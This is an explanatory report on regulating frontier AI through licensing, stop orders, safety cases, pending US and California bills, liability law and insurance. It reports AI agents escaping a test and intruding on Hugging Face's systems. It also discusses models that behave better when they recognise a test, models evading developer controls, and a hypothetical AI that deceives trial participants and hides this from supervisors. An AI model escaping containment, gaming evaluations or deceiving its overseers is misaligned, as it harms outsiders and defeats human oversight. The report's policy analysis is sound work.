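New York opened its registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and public money, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' frameworks. Chip Dispatch reports that the supervising body is a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. A state spokesperson would not give details of how it would act against companies that fail to register.

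SB 53 created no comparable body. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but its main experience is with fires, floods and earthquakes. The Attorney General's lawyers can demand documents and hire experts once they have opened a case. Nobody in the state government has the regular job of comparing each new framework with each new model's documents to catch omissions such as a missing risk tier, which a small nonprofit did in September 2026.

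## Licences, approvals and stop orders

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it acts, so an authority can refuse while the harm can still be avoided. A fine comes only after a breach and, in a severe accident, after the harm has been done.

Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General must show that a developer broke a rule, so a developer can usually go ahead when the evidence about a model is unclear. A licence applicant must show that its product is safe enough, so unclear evidence is a reason to refuse.

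Withholding approval can cost a developer far more than a fine. A developer might rather pay California's $1 million fine than run a $20 million test. But if it could not sell its new model without passing the test, and the model would earn $100 million a month, skipping the test would cost it $100 million a month. It also could not expect to sell the model unnoticed, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale.

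With stop orders, by contrast, the developer needs no permission, but an authority can order it to halt. The authority has to show why the activity should stop, and the activity continues until then.

### Permission to train, to use and to release

An authority could require permission at several points in a model's life. Requiring it earlier prevents more kinds of harm, but the authority has less evidence on which to base its decision.

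| Permission | Evidence available | Dangers it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | Planned computing power, security arrangements, results from smaller models | Theft or escape of a model during training | No finished model exists to test |
| To use internally | Tests of the model itself | Escape, misuse by staff, unsupervised AI research | Outsiders can't easily see unauthorised use |
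| To release | Tests of the model and its public safeguards | Misuse by customers | The developer may already have used the model for months |

Requiring approval before release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can switch it off within minutes. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so a stop order would come too late.

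### How a nuclear plant gets and loses its licence

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a commercial reactor. Under the traditional procedure, it first gets a construction permit and then an operating licence.

1. The company submits a preliminary safety report, which describes the site and the design and calculates what would happen in accidents such as a burst cooling pipe. It also submits an environmental report and evidence that it can pay for the plant.
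2. The NRC's engineers compare the report with a published review plan, question the company in writing and publish their own evaluation. A committee of independent experts gives the commissioners a second opinion.
3. The NRC holds a hearing, in which people who live nearby can ask to take part. The company has the burden of proof.
4. If the NRC grants the permit, the company builds the plant while inspectors check the work.
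5. Before loading fuel, the company submits a final safety report, with emergency plans and proposed operating limits. The engineers and the expert committee review the plant again before the NRC decides on the operating licence.

The licence still binds the company afterwards. If an emergency pump fails, for example, the operator must typically repair it within 72 hours or begin shutting the reactor down. Changes that would more than minimally increase the risk of an accident need fresh approval.

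The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspends a licence by issuing a written order that gives its reasons. The company normally has 20 days to answer and can demand a hearing, where the NRC's staff bear the burden of proof. If public safety requires it, or the violation was deliberate, the order takes effect immediately, before any hearing. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

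Closing a working plant costs its owner money every day, so regulators are under pressure to wait, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. A regulator that refuses permission before a plant opens faces less of that pressure, because nobody depends on the plant yet.

### What the FAA left to Boeing

An airliner also needs approval before it can carry passengers. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree which regulations apply to the design and how to show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then runs the tests and calculations, and the FAA reviews the results. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf.

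Boeing applied in January 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design. At first the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

One new feature was a program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. Originally, the program could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and made the program work at low speeds too, but did not send certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the Inspector General that they had not known.

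MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a malfunction within seconds. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push a Lion Air jet down repeatedly until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed two days later.

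Delegation contributed to these failures by leaving the FAA dependent on what Boeing told it. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing's authorised engineers also worked for a company that wanted the aircraft finished, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 internal survey reported undue pressure.

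Delegation alone does not explain the crashes, though, because the FAA also relied on it between February 2009 and January 2025, when American airlines had no major crash. A more plausible lesson is that a regulator should review new and safety-critical features itself and require notice of every change to them. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act for it, and made it unlawful for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with their work.

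AI developers change their products far more often than aircraft makers do. If an authority approves a model that has no internet access, the approval should lapse when the developer adds that access. Otherwise the authority, like the FAA's engineers, could have a sound assessment of a version that no longer exists.

### What a safety case has to prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator had to explain why its own platform was safe, instead of only showing that it had followed general rules.

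Suppose a developer claims that releasing a model would not make a biological attack appreciably more likely. It could support the claim in either of two ways:

- The model cannot guide a novice through the hardest steps. The evidence would be tests with the safeguards switched off.
- The model could do this, but its safeguards would prevent it. The evidence would be failed attempts by skilled testers to get past the filters, together with proof that thieves could not steal the weights and remove the filters.

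The developer needs only one of these arguments, but the second depends on both the filters and the security working. A reviewer would look for assumptions that could invalidate the reasoning if they were wrong, such as the assumption that the testers had found everything the model can do.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for a model's safety into four types: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could cause one, and that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it fails as models improve. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, so it could hardly argue that the model is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack.

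Nuclear engineers can often support their safety arguments with numbers. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency pumps fail once in 100 attempts, that sequence of events should damage the reactor once in 100,000 years. The NRC's benchmark for all such sequences together is one case of core damage in 10,000 years. No one has a comparable figure for how often an AI model will evade its developer's controls, and regulators have not agreed on how rare that would need to be.

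How well a licence protects the public depends on how well the test behind it identifies dangerous models. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, and the test wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. If the test catches 80% of the dangerous models, the authority approves 865 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The share of dangerous models falls from 5% to 1.2%. But if models recognise the test and behave better during it, so that it catches only 20% of the dangerous ones, the authority approves 40 dangerous models. Their share then falls only to 4.5%, and the authority still rejects 95 safe models.

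An official approval can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but a review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

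### Which powers are law

Of the main powers and proposals below, only the EU's was law in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill; proposed on 23 July 2026 and since revised | Block dangerous models |
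| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft; outline published on 19 November 2026 | Test models before internal use or release, block them, limit the growth of capabilities, issue emergency halts |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill; introduced on 3 December 2026 | Forbid release without approval |
| AB 1 | California bill; introduced on 7 December 2026 | Suspend training, use or release in an emergency |
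| SB 27 | California bill; introduced on 7 December 2026 | Cap computing power for research, delay internal use |

The EU does not license models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for the strictest rules, but it can release the model without waiting for approval. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. The Commission had announced no such measure by 6 December. The power covers only the EU market, so it would not prevent a developer in California from using the model internally.

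### The federal proposals

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals differ in what happens if the government does nothing.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep advanced models off the market until the government approved them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, has no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have less to cite when they called a model dangerous. The original was a bipartisan bill whose requirements varied with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for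 advanced AI*, 2026). Its lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revision.

Both bills rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. Unlike Boeing's authorised engineers, who worked for Boeing, these evaluators would not be the developer's employees, but they could face similar pressure if the developer chose and paid them.

The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It goes furthest on the speed of development, where the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

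The draft's sponsors describe its emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after Congress passed the law.

These proposals will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

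Proposals vary widely. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying their systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

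Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would restrict the government's power to block models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

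Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The main difficulty is the word "imminent", because officials may have good evidence that a model could help make a weapon but none that anyone is about to use it that way. A strict threshold protects developers from an official who wants to block a model for political reasons, but a right to a prompt court hearing could provide some of the same protection.

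### California's emergency orders and speed limits

AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, internal use or release. Developers would also have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally. One such threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, potentially faster than people can supervise.

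A stop order works only if the developer can carry it out, and thousands of agents may be running on several companies' servers when the order arrives. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

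State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is designed to slow AI development before an emergency. Developers would publish monthly reports, verified by others, on how they divide their computing power among research, customers and risk reduction. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could cap the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for risk reduction, and delay internal use of models that automate AI research. The bill targets the five fastest-moving developers, and the Office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

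A cap on the share of computing power a company may use for research has a loophole. If a company with 100,000 chips may use half of them for research, buying another 100,000 to serve customers raises its research limit from 50,000 chips to 100,000. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who liked other parts of the bill was uneasy about caps of this kind. SB 27 could also lead to direct limits on how fast capabilities advance, which would close the loophole but require a reliable way to measure capabilities.

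Mowshowitz endorses the bill. A year earlier he would not have endorsed one like it, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks automated AI research is close enough to justify that risk. Other California legislators have gone further and proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

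### Objections to licensing

Licensing can take years. The reactor company NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for design approval, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years to complete the process. AI developers release new models every few months, so even a much shorter review could delay a whole generation of models.

Legislators can speed up reviews by setting deadlines and charging fees that pay for more reviewers. The United States did both for drug reviews from 1992, and the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But deadlines can weaken the review. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although officials at the drug agency disputed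 some of the data.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. If a two-month review costs $200 million and catches 80% of models that would otherwise each cause $50 billion in damage, it pays for itself when a model has more than a 0.5% chance of being that dangerous. Licensing therefore makes more sense for a few frontier models than for AI in general.

Critics also argue that licences protect established companies. A $20 million application would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales but 20% for one with $100 million. Established companies could lobby for expensive requirements that keep newcomers out. The American proposals reduce this risk by focusing on the largest developers. SB 27 would favour newcomers, because it restrains the leaders and leaves smaller rivals free to catch up. The risk would return if legislators extended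 the same requirements to smaller developers.

A regulator may not understand the evidence well enough to judge it. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, reviewers can refuse a weak application without proving that the model is dangerous, but they still need enough expertise to recognise a weak one. The FAA's certification engineers understood aircraft well but missed the change to MCAS because nobody had told them about it. An AI regulator would need skilled staff, the developer's raw test results and a law requiring the developer to disclose changes. An independent expert committee like the NRC's could give a second opinion without the state having to hire every specialist permanently.

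A developer could also release a model somewhere else. In 2024 Meta withheld an advanced open-weight model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but offered it elsewhere. Blocking a model in one market does not protect people there from an attacker who uses it in another. The power to block models is more useful to a country where the developers have their staff and computers, because that country can regulate training and internal use as well as sales. Even the United States could not stop a foreign developer from releasing a comparable model, though it could stop its own developers from releasing a dangerous one.

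A model can cause harm before anyone tries to release it. Most of the Hugging Face intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to sell, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented it. The SAFE AI Act draft would require tests before internal deployment, but the OpenAI agents escaped during a test. An authority that requires test results before it grants permission therefore has to regulate the testing too, for example by requiring a network with no route to the internet and a person with the power to end the test. The state could have used an emergency order under AB 1 to stop the evaluation in June, but only if someone had told it about the evaluation.

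## Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens. A developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent one, even if no official learns of a dangerous test beforehand.

Suppose a better-isolated test network costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The network reduces expected damages by $5 million, so a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would buy it. If victims had to prove so much that they would win only 30% of the time, the expected saving would fall to $1.5 million, less than the price of the network, and the developer would do better without it. How strongly liability deters carelessness therefore depends on what victims have to prove.

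### What a victim has to prove

Three legal standards could apply to an AI accident. The table shows how each would have applied to the July 2026 breach if Hugging Face had sued OpenAI.

| Standard | What the claimant must prove | The July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the claimant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and so caused the loss | Staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June, which is good evidence of carelessness |
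| Product liability | A product was defective when the company supplied it, and the defect caused the harm | Difficult, because most of the intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI never sold |
| Strict liability | The developer's activity caused the harm, however careful the developer was | OpenAI has already traced the intrusion to its agents, but a court would first have to accept that this standard applies |

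In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In practice, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, which helps a lax developer if its rivals are equally lax. American courts also generally refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. If an AI agent disabled a hospital, an injured patient could sue, but a supplier that couldn't sell to the hospital for a week might get nothing.

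Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. In many American states, someone who alleges a defective design must show that a safer design was feasible. Nobody can point to the faulty part among a model's billions of weights, so a claimant would more likely challenge a choice the developer made about the system around the model, such as leaving out a filter. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, as long as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

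American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and to keeping wild animals. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes a software company's security chief who compared the summer's incidents to leaving a tiger's cage unlocked. Strict liability is harsher than a rule against leaving the cage unlocked, because it makes the owner liable for harm the tiger does after escaping even if the cage was locked.

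The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. Developers also have a reason to look for precautions that no rival has adopted, whereas negligence mostly rewards them for matching established practice. Critics fear that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only where the risks exceed the expected benefits, and that governments can directly subsidise research with wide public benefits.

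### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, whatever the standard of liability. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. A developer that can pay at most $100 billion would go bankrupt, so its expected payment is only $100 million, a tenth of the expected loss.

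Suppose that a precaution costing $300 million would halve the risk. Society would save $500 million on average, but the developer would save only $50 million, so it would not take the precaution. Raising the standard from negligence to strict liability would not change this, because the developer already expects to lose everything it owns if the harm occurs.

### Charging for the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. If an AI system causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Punitive damages are sums beyond the victim's own loss, which courts normally use to punish and deter.

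In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

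An award of $2 billion is the right size only if every such deployment ends in a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer's expected payment falls to $200 million, and a court would have to award $20 billion to raise it back to $2 billion. If one in a hundred does, the award would have to be $200 billion, twice what the developer in the earlier example could pay. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect such warning shots to be rare.

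Existing law is another obstacle. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil concedes that claimants could rarely prove either in AI cases. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's loss will be constitutional. For a $10 million loss, that ratio would usually allow at most $90 million, less than a twentieth of the punitive damages in Weil's example. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement but not the constitutional limit, although Weil notes that some precedents allow higher multiples.

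The jury also has to estimate the 0.2%. Weil argues that regulators must make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to be, and with less evidence, since a jury can study how a particular system failed. This is a fair reply to those who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's figure reliable, and the award changes in proportion to that figure. If the jury had settled on 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million.

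Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the clinical trial example, a developer could block its system from recruiting volunteers without making it any less likely to deceive people. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online discussion of the idea, Weil agrees this is a danger. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm also prevents the large one.

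Large damages awards for near misses would also give developers more reason to hide them, which could undo some of the benefit of safe harbours for reporting.

The proposal also depends on someone being willing to sue. The Hugging Face breach was close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, since the damage was limited but the agents had escaped their developer's control. However, Hugging Face decided not to sue, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026).

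*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists harms that lawsuits would miss even under Weil's proposal. A developer that publishes details of its methods may help its rivals catch up, which pushes the leaders to take less care, but no court would hold that developer responsible for an accident at another company. Foreign developers may have no assets that a court can seize, and officials respond more to politics than to damages. Companies will also spend too little on safety research because their competitors can use the results for free. Weil would use prizes and subsidies to correct this underspending.

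### The suits against OpenAI

Most states that have sued OpenAI accuse it of harming its own users. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

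California's November suit against OpenAI is more relevant to AI safety rules because it concerns the attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). This objection has some basis, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems.

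The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had sued OpenAI first, in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly causing unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

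LASST also relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it. LASST may also struggle to show that it can sue, because the computer-crime law lets the owner or lessee of the computers or data sue for damages, and LASST is neither.

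### Liability in new legislation

SB 53 gives victims no right to damages. Legislators dropped liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against the bill, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the final text did not require proof of carelessness, it would impose a form of strict liability that a victim like Hugging Face could rely on. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). It was still a draft in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told legislators that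 AI companies want an exemption from liability and that he opposes one.

The EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they do have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

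Only individuals can claim under these rules, for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. If an AI agent attacked a company's servers, the company would have to claim under a different law. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped companies as well by letting courts presume that a developer's carelessness had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

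### Whether hacking laws apply

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which allows both prosecutions and civil suits. The Act is hard to apply to OpenAI because it punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and no one at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that a provision on recklessness might be used to hold AI companies liable. It argues that a company behaves recklessly if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, sets the model to find software weaknesses and leaves it connected to the outside world. The paper cites the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university and military computers in 1988 and caused damage without further direction from him.

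The cited provision is too narrow to support this argument. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so recklessness about the access is not enough. Morris intended the access, since he wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI told its agents to take a test.

A court would also have to decide whose access it was. In a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a court held that when an AI agent helped someone use a website, the person, not the AI tool, accessed it. Ropes & Gray (2026) note that the result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the website. The court's reasoning is of little help to OpenAI, which was running the agents itself with no customer directing them.

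Prosecutors have shown little interest so far. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit crimes. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the attacks. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks prosecutors should test the existing law anyway, and that Congress should extend it to companies that recklessly cause break-ins through their agents.

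Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would do something similar, with both criminal and civil liability (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, according to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing this, because it was measuring its agents' hacking skills when they escaped.

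### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect the developer, refuse cover until the developer fixes a weakness, and charge more for riskier conduct. If cover costs $40 million a year for a developer that tests agents on a network connected to the internet, and $25 million for one that isolates them, isolation saves the developer $15 million in its next budget, whereas without insurance it would only reduce the chance of a disaster.

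Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk are likely to outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI businesses, although the company did not fund the research.

Trout argues that insurance can improve safety only if something is already making companies too careless and the insurer is able and willing to correct it. Customers often punish a company whose products harm them, so he sees the most potential for insurance in large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders. One of his examples, written before the summer of 2026, is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

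He had expected, as he had argued in earlier work, that AI developers take too little care mainly because they are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they might owe. To test this, he asked whether each company could pay $20 billion, his estimate of about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money after an accident, when investors could be least willing to provide it.

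Trout concludes that other pressures matter more for the largest developers:

- They are racing for a market that their leaders expect to be enormous.
- Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while competitors share the benefits.
- A serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the loss.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

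His finding concerns losses of $20 billion, so it does not close the gap in the $1 trillion example. Every developer is judgment-proof in a disaster that large, and insurance adds little to what they can pay. Adding $20 billion of cover to a developer's own $100 billion raises the expected payment from $100 million to $120 million, against an expected loss of $1 billion. The case for insurance rests on the insurer's inspections and conditions, which might prevent large disasters as well as smaller ones.

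### Two ways to require insurance

Trout compares two laws that would force developers to buy insurance. The weaker one would require many AI companies to hold about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own, and would face no outside scrutiny.

The stronger law would apply only to the few frontier developers. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer they did not own. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of such cover would cost roughly 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million.

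Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to, the government could make existing insurers form a pool. Either body would probably have a monopoly, which Trout thinks would help. An insurer with competitors gains less from safety research, because they can use the results to undercut its prices. But a mutual of five developers would be controlled by the companies it inspects.

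Critics doubt that anyone can price these risks, and the history of insurance partly supports them. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers did better with nuclear accidents, which they knew were possible. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

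Trout infers that insurers can price a recognised danger even with little data, but fail to price one they have not thought of. AI developers and governments have already named biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers, so insurers would know of some dangers from the start. But AI models change faster than nuclear reactors, whose designs stay much the same for decades, so a premium based on last year's models may be wrong for this year's.

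Insurers can also respond to liability without making anyone safer. Some have helped customers avoid lawsuits through box-ticking or by hiding information. A negligence rule encourages this, because an insurer has little to pay if its customers meet the industry standard, even a poor one. Under strict liability, the insurer pays even if the customer met the standard, so it gains more from preventing the accident.

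### What insurers cover and exclude

In 2025, few insurance policies mentioned AI. Trout found that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as bad advice, faulty code and copyright claims. Policies offered almost no cover for catastrophes. They generally excluded acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limited the payment for any one event.

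Insurers have begun to stop covering ordinary AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A few specialist insurers, however, sell policies for AI failures, usually for tens of millions of dollars at most. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

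Insurers find it harder to price cover when it is unclear who is liable. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

### How Price–Anderson insures nuclear plants

The United States met a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with a limit on what the industry would have to pay. Under the current rules, money for the victims of an accident would come from two layers:

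1. The operator must carry $500 million of insurance for each site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides it.
2. If the damage is greater, the operators of all the large commercial reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this layer holds almost $16 billion.

The industry's liability is capped at a little over $16 billion. Congress has promised to decide what to do about any damage beyond that, which could mean charging taxpayers. In 2024, Congress extended the system to the end of 2065.

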